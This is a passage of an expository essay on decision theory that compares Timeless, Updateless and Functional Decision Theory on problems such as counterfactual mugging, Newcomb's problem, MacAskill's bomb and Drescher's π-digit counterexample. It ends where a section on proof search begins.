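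Someone who could decide before the toss would choose to be a payer, because payers have an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusers gain nothing. Even a causal agent would commit to paying if he could do so before the forecast.

Under TDT, however, the agent should refuse once it has seen the coin. Its output affects the forecast but not the toss, so the agent holds heads fixed. On heads, the forecast doesn't change what anyone receives. Setting the output to "pay" therefore costs the agent $100, while "refuse" costs nothing.

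| What the agent knows | Does it depend on the agent's output? | How a TDT agent treats it |
|---|---|---|
| It likes gum | No | Holds it fixed |
| The driver brought it to the city | Yes, through her forecast | Works it out again for each option |
| The coin landed heads | No | Holds it fixed |

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky defends paying the driver as dynamically and reflectively consistent, which means roughly that the agent does what it would earlier have wanted itself to do and has no reason to replace its own decision rule. TDT's refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging is awkward by that standard, because a TDT agent that expected the coin toss would want to replace its rule with one that pays.

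A defender of TDT can reply that the hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, whereas someone who pays after heads is $100 poorer and has received nothing. She would have benefited only if the coin had landed tails. This reply makes refusing to pay look sensible after the toss, but refusing still conflicts with what she would have chosen beforehand.

### Choosing as if before the observation

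In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai set out a theory on which the agent pays, which became Updateless Decision Theory (UDT). He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, *S*, that receives an input *X* containing all its memories and observations and must return an output *Y*. *S* cares about a list of programs that represent ways the universe might be, some of which call *S* as a subroutine. For each possible *Y*, it estimates how all the programs would run if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*. It then returns the *Y* with the highest expected utility.

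The agent uses its input only to determine which of its outputs it is choosing, never to eliminate programs or change their weights. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and the coin can land either way. If *S* returns "pay" on the input "heads", the final balance is $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. If *S* returns "refuse", the balance is $100 in both cases. The algorithm therefore pays when its input is "heads".

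Returning "pay" can be worthwhile even if the predictor is quite unreliable. If it raises the probability of a favourable forecast by *d*, the agent gains an average of 0.5 × $10,000 × *d* − 0.5 × $100, which is positive when *d* is more than one percentage point.

Such an agent can still learn, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it states a probability of red and gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Its answer after a first red ball affects its score only in the cases where the first ball is red. In those cases, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so it gets the best average score by saying 4/9. An agent that updated its beliefs would say the same. UDT and ordinary updating lead to different acts only when an output also matters in cases that the agent's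 observations rule out, as in counterfactual mugging.

Dai treats the weights on the programs as part of the agent's preferences. An agent that knows the coin landed heads should pay if it still cares about what would have happened on tails, and refuse if it has stopped caring. This makes UDT coherent, but it gives an agent that has stopped caring no reason to change its preferences.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes UDT as even stranger than TDT. A UDT agent counts every instance of its computation that has received the same input, including instances that a predictor imagines in a universe known to be impossible. Yudkowsky's example is a universe in which the third decimal digit of π is 3 instead of 1. Dai lists two large gaps in his algorithm. It relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to estimate what would follow from each output, and someone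 would have to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

In the 2009 version, an agent chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai found a case where this fails and revised the theory in February 2010. Suppose a predictor copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy picks A or B, and each gets $10 if they pick differently. The copies have different inputs, so if each considers only its own output, neither has a reason to prefer one letter. In the revised theory, an agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every possible input. If both copies compare the same four policies and break ties the same way, they choose the same one, such as "A if 1, B if 2".

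### What Functional Decision Theory changes

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as the principle that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. In their notation, *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* is its graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what it has observed. The agent chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

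E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where *V* is utility. The formula differs from CDT's in two ways. An FDT agent intervenes on an output instead of a physical act, as a TDT agent does. It also responds to observations differently. When a causal agent sees something new, he conditions on it. An FDT agent keeps the same distribution and intervenes on a different node, the one for its function's output given the new observation.

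The second change also distinguishes FDT from TDT. A TDT agent conditions on what it has seen unless the fact depends on its output, so it holds the coin fixed. An FDT agent that sees heads intervenes on the node for its output given heads, and the coin still has a 50% chance of landing either way. Yudkowsky and Soares don't work through counterfactual mugging, but under their formula the agent values paying at $4,950, so it pays.

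They say little about TDT. They list Yudkowsky's 2010 report among several "ideas reminiscent of FDT", along with Dai's post and Drescher's work, and credit the report with the argument about binding commitments. In two notes, they say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses policies, as in the revised UDT, but leave it out because they think it matters only in problems with several agents.

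The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows how their formula works. The player sees that both boxes are full. Let *q* be her probability of taking both boxes if she had instead seen the large one empty, and suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Then

EU(leave the $1,000) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000q = $990,000 + $10q

EU(take both) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000q = $10,010 + $990q.

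The agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she is ignoring information. What she sees determines which output she is choosing, and if she had seen an empty box, she would have been choosing a different output.

FDT applies the same reasoning to blackmail. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. To avoid harming herself, she starts the program only if she forecasts that the victim will pay. Victims who follow causal or evidential decision theory pay once the program is running, so she targets them. A victim who follows FDT refuses, because if its decision function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably never have started the program.

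Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. A person who would pay always loses $1,000, while a person who would refuse loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. A victim who follows FDT therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, when they know that the forecast was wrong and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. TDT's rule also implies that the victim should refuse, because the letter depends on a forecast of the victim's choice.

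| Problem | CDT | EDT, without the tickle defence | TDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gum and abscesses | chews | abstains | chews | chews |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Termite letter | refuses | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Hitchhiker, once in the city | refuses | refuses | pays | pays |
| Blackmail, once the letter has come | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |
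| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | refuses | refuses | refuses | pays |

### The bomb

The blackmail victim accepts a large and certain loss because people who would do so seldom get blackmailed. The philosopher William MacAskill gave an extreme example of this feature of FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she had simulated the agent and forecast that it would take the right-hand box. She would have put no bomb there if she had forecast that it would take the left-hand box. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining all this, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice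 can't affect its reputation or any later forecast.

| | Cost as judged before the forecast | Cost once the agent sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the left-hand box | one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death | certain death |
| Takes the right-hand box | $100, almost certainly | $100 |

An FDT agent compares the costs in the middle column and takes the bomb. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the highest payoff. Causal and evidential agents satisfy the principle here by paying the $100. This objection is separate from his doubts about whether physical facts determine which computation a process carries out.

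Defenders of FDT reply that almost nobody who would take the left-hand box ever sees a bomb in it. Of a trillion trillion such agents, about one burns to death and the rest save $100 each. Someone choosing a policy before the forecast would therefore choose to take the left-hand box, unless they valued their life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted this reasoning in the blackmail case. MacAskill can accept all this and still answer that it shows which kind of agent it is best to be, whereas the agent looking at the bomb is asking what to do now. Lewis made much the same reply about the millions in Newcomb's problem.

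A defender can also question whether the agent should be so sure the bomb is real. Like Andy, the agent may not be able to rule out being the predictor's simulation. An agent that would take the left-hand box should be almost certain that it is the simulation, because the original would see a bomb only if the predictor had made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. If the agent cares about the original, even causal reasoning then favours the left-hand box. But this argument changes the problem, because MacAskill's agent is certain that it will burn if it takes that box. The predictor could also make her forecast without showing anyone a simulated bomb.

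An FDT agent that values its life at $10 million takes the bomb whenever the predictor errs less often than about once in 100,000 forecasts. The case therefore doesn't depend on odds of a trillion trillion to one, about which some readers may distrust any intuition.

Accepting Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave an agent worse off. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is certain what each option will bring, so the principle implies that she should keep her $1,000, and a driver who knows that she accepts it will leave her in the desert. Someone who wants to pay the driver and avoid the bomb therefore needs a narrower principle. One candidate relies on the fact that a hitchhiker who pays confirms an accurate forecast, whereas an agent can take the left-hand box only if the forecast was wrong. But a blackmail victim can likewise refuse only if the forecast was wrong, so this principle would require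 the victim to pay, and blackmailers would have a reason to target anyone who followed it.

MacAskill criticizes FDT, but TDT has the same problem. The bomb's presence depends on a prediction of the agent's output, so a TDT agent recalculates whether the bomb is there for each option, just as it does with the ride to the city. Holding the coin's result fixed costs a TDT agent an expected $4,950 in counterfactual mugging, and it doesn't stop the agent from taking the box with the bomb.

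## When a forecast shares the agent's computation

Under TDT, Andy should take one box because the predictor's simulation runs the same computation as he does. Most forecasters don't work that way. A predictor might take a shortcut, simulate Andy roughly, judge him after a conversation, or look up where he was born. In each case, Andy has to work out how much the forecast depends on the output of his computation.

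Let f₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full if his computation returns "opaque box alone", and f₂ the probability that it is full if his computation returns "both boxes". Then

EU(opaque box alone) = 1,000,000f₁

EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000f₂ + 1,000.

If *d* = f₁ − f₂, taking one box is better by 1,000,000*d* − 1,000 dollars, so Andy should take one box whenever *d* is greater than 0.001. With an exact simulation, *d* is 1. For a causal agent, *d* is always 0 once the predictor has moved.

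### Shortcuts and coloured walls

A predictor can get the same answer as Andy without going through the same steps. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who was told at school to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A predictor could likewise skip any part of Andy's thinking that provably makes no difference to his choice. Andy's computation and the predictor's could not then return different answers without contradiction, so Yudkowsky gives them a single logical node. In TDT, two processes can share a node if their outputs must match, even if one takes far longer.

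Andy may not be sure that the predictor uses such a method. Yudkowsky handles this with a gating variable that determines which computation the predictor's hardware runs. Suppose Andy thinks the predictor's computation is equivalent to his with probability *m*, and that otherwise the forecast has nothing to do with him. Then *d* equals *m*. Even if *m* is only 1%, the expected payoff from taking one box is $9,000 higher than from taking both.

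A simulation may also differ from Andy's situation in ways that probably don't matter. Suppose the real Andy is in a room with green walls and the simulated Andy is in one with blue walls. A computation has all its inputs fixed, so these are strictly two different computations. Yudkowsky expects them to return the same answer, although he cannot prove it. His predictor runs a million simulations in rooms of every colour except green. If 999 in 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor forecasts with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will too.

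This works only if Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room. If he knew, he could take both boxes in a green room and one box in any other, and the simulations would mislead the predictor. Andy would also be hard to predict if he were undecided, because a tiny disturbance might change his mind. Yudkowsky doubts that this often happens to people who choose for good reasons. He adds that a philosopher who argues at length that such disturbances would defeat the predictor probably has strong enough opinions to be easy to predict.

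### The arrow from the computation to the forecast

Suppose instead that the predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, using a method that isn't equivalent to Andy's computation. Representing the two computations as unconnected logical nodes would make the forecast independent of Andy's choice, so an observer who saw him take one box would learn nothing about its contents. Yudkowsky therefore draws an arrow from Andy's logical node to an ordinary physical variable for the forecast, and specifies the probability of each forecast given each possible output. Here *d* is 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998.

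Mathematicians already use methods that are only probably right about fixed facts. Yudkowsky's example is the Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers, which checks a number against randomly chosen bases. A number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so its chance of passing ten independent checks is at most 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Yudkowsky draws the arrow from the computation to the forecast, although the reverse arrow could represent the same correlation. He chooses this direction because the predictor would change its simulation to match if someone altered a parameter of Andy's algorithm, whereas Andy would behave as before if the predictor altered its simulation. Yudkowsky makes the forecast a physical variable because only one instance of it matters, and because anyone who examined the predictor could find out whether its approximation goes wrong.

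Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes the problem to causal graphs, which don't suit relations between mathematical facts. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, someone who knows A can usually still learn something about D by observing B. But if A *implies* B, B implies C and C implies D, knowing A is enough to prove D. He leaves the search for a better method to others, and says people should abandon his device if it leads an agent to take seriously a world that the agent could know is inconsistent or very improbable.

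The arrow lets TDT cover predictors that don't run the agent's computation, but Yudkowsky gives no general rule for when to draw it.

### A forecast based on nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor that goes by the player's nationality and ignores how the player reasons. It fills the opaque box for Scots, because they tend to take one box, and leaves it empty for the English, because they tend to take both.

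Suppose that there are equally many players of each nationality and that 90% of each group follow the pattern. The predictor is then right 90% of the time. A player who knows she is English should take both boxes under any of these theories, since her opaque box is empty. The theories differ on what a foundling should do if she thinks she has a 50% chance of being Scottish. The table compares her expected payoffs with those of a player whose forecast comes from a simulation that is also right 90% of the time. In both cases, the causal agent gives the box a 50% chance of being full.

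| How the predictor works | CDT: one box, both | EDT: one box, both | TDT: one box, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | $500,000, $501,000 | $900,000, $101,000 | $500,000, $501,000 |
| Simulation | $500,000, $501,000 | $900,000, $101,000 | $900,000, $101,000 |

An evidential agent treats taking one box as a sign that she is Scottish. A TDT agent holds her nationality fixed, as she would a gene, because it doesn't depend on her computation's output. So *d* is 0 and she takes both boxes. If the predictor uses a simulation, *d* is 0.8 and she takes only one box.

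The two predictors could have identical records, so a TDT agent can't decide what to do from accuracy alone, but it could use the results of an experiment. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to critics of FDT, recommends testing predictors with randomised trials. One could pick Scottish players at random and, before the forecast, persuade them to take both boxes. If their opaque boxes are still full, the predictor is going by nationality. If the boxes are now empty, the forecast depends on the players' decisions.

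MacAskill objects that very few ways of predicting people involve running their algorithm. A predictor might rely on a player's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box in the player's favourite colour to make it hard to resist. He concludes that FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it. The objection is weaker against TDT, since Yudkowsky's arrow doesn't require the predictor to run Andy's computation. A player's past choices, for example, may be outputs of nearly the same computation.

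In the nationality case, TDT recommends both boxes, and its defenders can say that this is right. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* points out that a Scot who understands this predictor can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Abram Demski, who defends similar theories, likewise argues in a comment on MacAskill's essay that supporters of FDT needn't want to take one box whenever a choice is merely correlated with a forecast. But he also has some sympathy for the objection and thinks that FDT takes both boxes more often than its supporters would like.

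Demski adds a complication by supposing that 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, and that the player is one of them. If her computation had returned "one box", the others in that group might have taken one box too, which would change the statistics behind the forecast.

Whether the shared computation affects the forecast depends on how many Scottish players share it and how many take one box for other reasons. Suppose the predictor looks only at nationality, and fills the box for any nationality in which more than half of past players took one box. Suppose 10% of Scottish players share this player's computation and another 45% take one box for other reasons. If her computation returns "one box", the Scottish total is 55% and her box is full. If it returns "both boxes", the total is 45% and her box is empty. She should therefore take one box. If 80%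 of Scots took one box for other reasons, her box would be full whatever her computation returned, so she should take both.

### Two calculators with different signs

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which processes carry out Andy's computation. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the negative of each answer, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreign country instead uses the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing physical settles which description is right. Whether Andy should take one box or both therefore depends on how the predictor's simulation is interpreted.

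He aims this objection at FDT, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes as relying on "subjunctive dependence" between different implementations of a decision function. The objection applies equally to TDT, which also requires an agent to identify the instances of its computation.

The symbols themselves cause no trouble. If Yudkowsky's calculator on Neptune follows the foreign convention, the observer can keep her logical node for 678 × 987 and expect Neptune's screen to show −669,186 if Mongolia's shows 669,186. She makes the same bets whether or not she calls the two algorithms the same. Another reader of MacAskill's essay imagines a simulation that answers in French. Andy needs to know which answer leads the predictor to fill the box, but he doesn't need to decide whether "une boîte" is really the same output as "one box".

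MacAskill also raises a harder version of the objection. Most accounts of physical computation pair the states of a physical process with the states of a computation, and there may be many ways to do this. Under some pairing, part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision algorithm. If the agent supposed a different output, it would also have to suppose a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with its choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out, and calls this problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

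*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid the problem by not defining when two algorithms are the same. Its agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that match its own decision process once it relabels their inputs and outputs, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or searching for inputs on which the two differ. The match can be partial, since two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer and to nothing else. The agent weights each match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT's recommendation only if that raises its expected utility. Nobody has proposed a match between a person's brain and the US economy that the person could check and use, so the agent ignores the economy.

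This deals with the economy well enough in practice. A pairing that can be constructed only after both processes have finished gives no reason to think the economy would have gone differently if the agent had chosen differently. But what the agent should do now depends on which matches it can find, and the essay accepts that agents with different abilities will rightly decide differently.

### A test by inspection

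For another test, suppose the bystander who inspected Andy at 7 a.m. but couldn't simulate him also inspects the predictor. If it runs a simulation, she can still learn something about the forecast from Andy's choice. If it goes by nationality, she can read the forecast directly from Andy's records, so she learns nothing more about it from his choice.

The inspection test answers a recent objection. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that defenders of FDT can't explain the link between two different algorithms by the correlation between their outputs. He imagines an algorithm that checks whether a person has a certain lesion and, if so, makes them both less healthy and more likely to smoke. Smoking is then correlated with that algorithm's output, but giving up smoking wouldn't improve the person's health. The test gives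 the right result because someone who knows about the lesion already knows what the algorithm will do, and learns nothing more about the person's health from seeing whether they smoke.

The test has a drawback, since it depends on what the bystander can't calculate. As with the calculators, a logically omniscient observer would find no correlation, so the link between Andy and his simulation partly reflects the limits of whoever is reasoning about them. Demski accepts something like this and compares such links to probabilities, which many theorists already regard as subjective, though he concedes that adding more indeterminacy is a disadvantage.

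### How many agents change together

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) grew out of his referee's report for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He asks how many agents have to change when one of them supposes a different output, and doesn't discuss physical computation. On his reading, an agent that follows FDT supposes that FDT itself recommends a different act, so everyone who ever followed FDT in the same situation would have acted differently.

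His example is a man deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children.

Suppose he values not existing at 0, existing miserably at 80 and existing happily without children at 100, and let *p* be the probability that his father's decision matches his own. Having children is worth 80 and not having them is worth 100(1 − *p*), so he should have children if *p* is greater than 0.2. An agent in his position who follows causal decision theory doesn't have children and is better off.

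TDT reaches this result less often. Its agent supposes a different output for only one computation, and a father with different preferences or evidence would be carrying out another computation, even if he also followed TDT. But if the father's reasoning was the same, a TDT agent has to treat his own existence as depending on his choice, just as the hitchhiker treats her ride. The case is therefore an objection to TDT too, and its force depends on how alike father and son must be to count as carrying out the same computation.

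Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. We would then not have to specify who else shares its computation. But this doesn't settle whether a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also be that kind of agent, and the agent needs to know that to tell whether cooperating would lead to a better outcome for it.

Schwarz would rather get cooperation by changing what agents want. Suppose an agent cares equally about both players' scores. With the payoffs used earlier, if the other player cooperates, the combined score is 6 if the agent cooperates and 5 if it defects. If the other player defects, the totals are 5 and 2. Even a causal agent with these preferences therefore cooperates, whether or not the players are alike. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in a world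 like ours.

### Degrees of dependence

MacAskill also objects that small changes in a predictor's method can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion, makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent checks for the condition and puts the money in the box. MacAskill assumes that FDT would then recommend taking one box, because someone is making a prediction. But a commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied that the condition still comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it. The same is true in TDT's graph, so a TDT agent takes both boxes in either case.

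MacAskill's other example, which is harder to dismiss, is a long series of cases in which the physical condition gradually becomes more complicated, until it is a predictor that simulates the player. The advice has to change somewhere along the series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

Defenders answer that this kind of abrupt switch happens whenever someone picks the better of two options. A traveller choosing between two equally good hotels will switch when the other becomes a cent cheaper. If *d* rises smoothly along MacAskill's series, so does the advantage of taking one box. One box is worse by $100 at *d* = 0.0009 and better by $100 at *d* = 0.0011, so a mistake near the switch costs little. CDT also switches abruptly in the game where the predictor sometimes waits until the player has chosen. A causal agent goes from taking both boxes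 to taking one when the chance that the predictor waits passes 0.1%.

This reply assumes that *d* can take intermediate values. If a process either carries out Andy's computation or doesn't, *d* could jump from 0 to 1. Defenders therefore need dependence to come in degrees, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that they have no good way to measure those degrees. He asks whether changing his own algorithm would change his brother's, or that of an almost exact copy of himself. In his view, there is no privileged measure of how similar two algorithms are, apart from the correlation between their outputs.

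He is right that overall resemblance doesn't determine whether two agents choose alike. Andys in rooms of different colours can have different experiences throughout and still make the same choice, while two people who agree about everything except one preference can choose differently. TDT needs f₁ and f₂, the probabilities of a particular forecast given a particular output, rather than a measure of resemblance. Inspecting the predictor or running trials can help to estimate these probabilities. But a trial that persuades players to choose differently changes which computation they carry out, whereas a TDT agent considers what would follow if the same computation had a different output.

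Degrees of dependence therefore answer the objection about sudden switches, and they help with predictors that people can examine or test repeatedly. They help less when someone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against a person who thinks much as she does. With the payoffs used earlier, she should cooperate only if their moves have more than a 71% chance of matching, whichever move her computation returns. Two careful judges might put that chance at 60% and 80%, and TDT gives them no way to settle which is right.

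## Supposing that a fixed computation had a different output

Andy's decision computation can return only one answer. If that answer is "opaque box alone", a world in which it returns "both boxes" is as impossible as a world in which 678 × 987 is 669,168. TDT still requires Andy to work out what he would receive for each answer. A supposition that a fixed computation had a different output is a logical counterfactual, and nobody has found a general method for working out what follows from one.

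Other decision theories face a similar difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will take exactly one act, so any theory that compares acts has to describe worlds in which the agent takes an act that it will not in fact take.

### Impossibilities the agent can already see

Yudkowsky defends TDT by pointing to what the agent knows while it is still choosing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, a causal agent considers a world in which it defects and its copy cooperates. It knows both players run the same computation, so it can rule out that world without working out the computation's output. A TDT agent considers a world in which both cooperate and a world in which both defect. One of these is also impossible, but the agent won't know which until it has finished deliberating. Likewise,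 the observer of the two calculators considered both possible products, but not a world in which the screens disagreed.

This distinction depends on the agent's ignorance, but an agent may know a lot about itself. Suppose Andy knows that he follows TDT and remembers that TDT recommends one box in games like this. He then knows what his computation will return, so he can see that "both boxes" is impossible. He still has to evaluate that option, because his reason for taking one box is that taking both would pay only $1,000. Like the causal agent, he is now considering a world he can see is inconsistent.

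The same thing can happen to an agent that knows nothing special about itself. If a player sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box, and knows that an infallible predictor fills it only for people who will leave the $1,000 behind, she can deduce that she will leave the $1,000 too. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* gives the predictor some chance of error to avoid the "distracting problem of conditioning on a visible impossibility".

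Yudkowsky describes a worse case of self-prediction, in which a player must pick red or green and will be shot for picking the wrong colour. A predictor tells the player that a simulation of them, given the same information, picked the wrong colour. If the player decides on red, they can infer that green is right, but if they then switch to green, they can infer the opposite. Yudkowsky thinks the player is doomed, but finds it unclear how TDT should represent the situation, because the right colour ought to stay fixed whichever one the player considers. Drescher replied that the two colours are equally bad given the available information, so the player may as well toss a coin. He added that a tentative choice isn't good evidence about the right colour if the player might still revise it.

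Self-prediction causes less trouble for TDT's arithmetic than for the argument from visible inconsistency. Andy's calculation doesn't use his probability for his own output, so being certain of that output does no harm. But he still needs the other factors, such as the probability that the simulation takes both boxes if *C* is "both boxes". He can't get this by conditioning, because he gives "both boxes" a probability of zero, so he has to get it from the arrows in the graph. The arrow is obvious when the other process is an exact copy, but not for most other mathematical facts.

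### Which other facts would change

No experiment can show which other mathematical facts would change with a computation's output, because nobody can change the output. We can't use logical implication to draw the arrows in the causal diagram either, because supposing a different output creates a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything. If Andy's computation returns "opaque box alone", then the statement "if it returned 'both boxes', 2 would equal 1" is true by the ordinary rules of logic.

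Mathematicians seem to have a more selective notion of dependence than logical implication. Yudkowsky's example is the Taniyama conjecture, a claim about certain curves. Mathematicians knew that it implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they regarded this as an important discovery. Nobody cares that "2 = 1" also implies Fermat's Last Theorem, although the implication is just as valid. But mathematicians have never written down the rules they use to tell such cases apart.

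TDT needs rules for supposing that a fixed computation had a different output. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says an agent should treat its choice as determining its own computation and every other computation that depends on it. Gary Drescher asked Yudkowsky what "depends" meant. Yudkowsky answered that another computation depends on the agent's if supposing different outputs for the agent's computation lets us infer something about the other's output that we couldn't infer from what we currently know. Drescher then published a counterexample in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010).

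### Drescher's problem

A player faces two transparent boxes, a small one holding $1,000 and a large one. The predictor uses an infallible simulator to find out whether she would take the large box alone if she saw $1,000,000 in it. It also picks an enormous number *i* at random and computes whether the *i*th digit of π is zero. It then fills the large box if either she would take that box alone or the digit is zero, but not both. The player knows all this and is told *i*, but she can't compute the digit, so she starts with a 10% probability that it is zero.

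| What she would do on seeing the large box full | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box alone | large box empty | large box full |
| Take both boxes | large box full | large box empty |

She now sees that the large box is full. She can infer that the digit isn't zero if she takes only that box, and that it is zero if she takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of π therefore depends on her choice.

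Suppose she values the digit being zero as much as a billion dollars. Under TDT she would take both boxes, because she would expect $1,001,000 and a zero digit instead of $1,000,000 and some other digit. Drescher considers this plainly wrong, since she has no influence over the digits of π.

Some readers of the post thought TDT should accept the result, because everyone who sees a full box and takes both has a zero digit. Drescher answered by imagining many players, each with a different *i*. About 10% of players have a zero digit, whether they would take one box or both. But 90% of the one-boxers find the million, compared with 10% of the two-boxers. Being a two-boxer therefore makes the large box more likely to be empty but doesn't affect the digit.

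Wei Dai worked the problem through with UDT, which ignores the fact that the box is full when it compares outputs. Suppose the player would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Then

EU(large box alone) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × ($1,000,000,000 + $1,000) = $100,900,100

EU(both boxes) = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × ($1,000,000,000 + $1,001,000) = $100,101,000.

The digit contributes $100,000,000 to each line, so it makes no difference, and the agent takes the large box alone.

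Yudkowsky called the difficulty "an unfinished part of the theory" and suggested two possible repairs. One was to draw a complete graph of mathematics, with arrows that show which facts make other facts true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning differently from what it learns by looking. The player knows only from looking in the box that exactly one of the two conditions holds, so the contents of the box should be a physical variable, with one arrow from the simulation and another from the digit. Intervening on her computation then changes the simulation and the contents but not the digit, just as emptying a bucket over the sidewalk does not change the weather.

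This repair also helps with another of his examples. A predictor truthfully tells an agent that the agent will make the same move in the Prisoner's Dilemma as Agent X, a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If the predictor knows this because it simulated the agent and compared the result with the paper, the agent's decision and the paper each have an arrow to the comparison, and neither has an arrow to the other. The agent should defect, because cooperating wouldn't change what is on the paper. If the agent had instead proved that two programs return the same output, without learning what it is, it should treat them as sharing a node.

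Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc, and Drescher doubted that the distinction behind it was real. Suppose an agent gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover and reads on the screen that it is true. The agent has learned a mathematical fact by looking at a physical object. If TDT forbids the agent to use that fact when working out what depends on what, the agent will make worse mistakes than before. If TDT allows it, the predictor can recreate the original problem. It can deduce from the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe that the large box is full, and tell the player while her eyes are shut, so that she knows the contents as a mathematical fact.

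Another reader suggested a narrower repair, under which an agent may infer one mathematical fact from another only by proof, and never by way of a physical observation. A commenter replied with a game in which this costs the player money. There are three boxes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A hidden computation also returns 0, 1 or 2. A perfect predictor forecasts the player's pick, subtracts it from the hidden number and displays the result. The prize depends on the sum of the hidden number and the pick: $1 if it is 0, $10 if it is 1 and $100 if it is 2. (In both sums, the numbers wrap around, so 3 counts as 0 and −1 counts as 2.)

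A player who sees 0 knows that the hidden number equals her pick. If she picks 1, the sum is 2 and she wins $100. Whatever number is on display, she wins $100 by picking the one after it. Under the narrower repair, she can't use the display to connect her pick to the hidden number, so every box looks equally good to her, with an average prize of $37.

An agent that chooses a policy does well in both games. The policy "pick the number after the one on display" wins $100 whatever the hidden number is, so the agent can choose it without supposing that its pick affects the hidden number. Judging policies as if the agent had not yet made the observation therefore removes the false connection between the agent's choice and the digit of π, but it doesn't explain which real connections to include.

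Drescher showed this by rewriting Dai's program for the problem. Dai's program calls the player's algorithm, *S*, once for the predictor's simulation and again for the real choice. Drescher's version simulates the player with a different algorithm, *S₁*, which happens to return the same output as *S*. The two programs describe the same physical events and give the same payoff for whatever *S* actually returns. But if the agent supposes a different output for *S*, the simulation's output changes in Dai's program and not in Drescher's, so the agent takes both boxes in Drescher's version. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one but wanted to know why. The theory was supposed to determine what depends on the choice, but whoever writes the program has already decided that.

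Dai replied that an agent would consider every possible program and find the ones that call it with the inputs it has received. This helps only if the agent can tell when something counts as a call to *S*. *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves that judgment to the agent's "mathematical intuition". Dai and Drescher both doubted that TDT's graph would still be useful once someone had a method for evaluating mathematical counterfactuals, since an agent could apply that method directly to the payoff.

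### Searching for proofs

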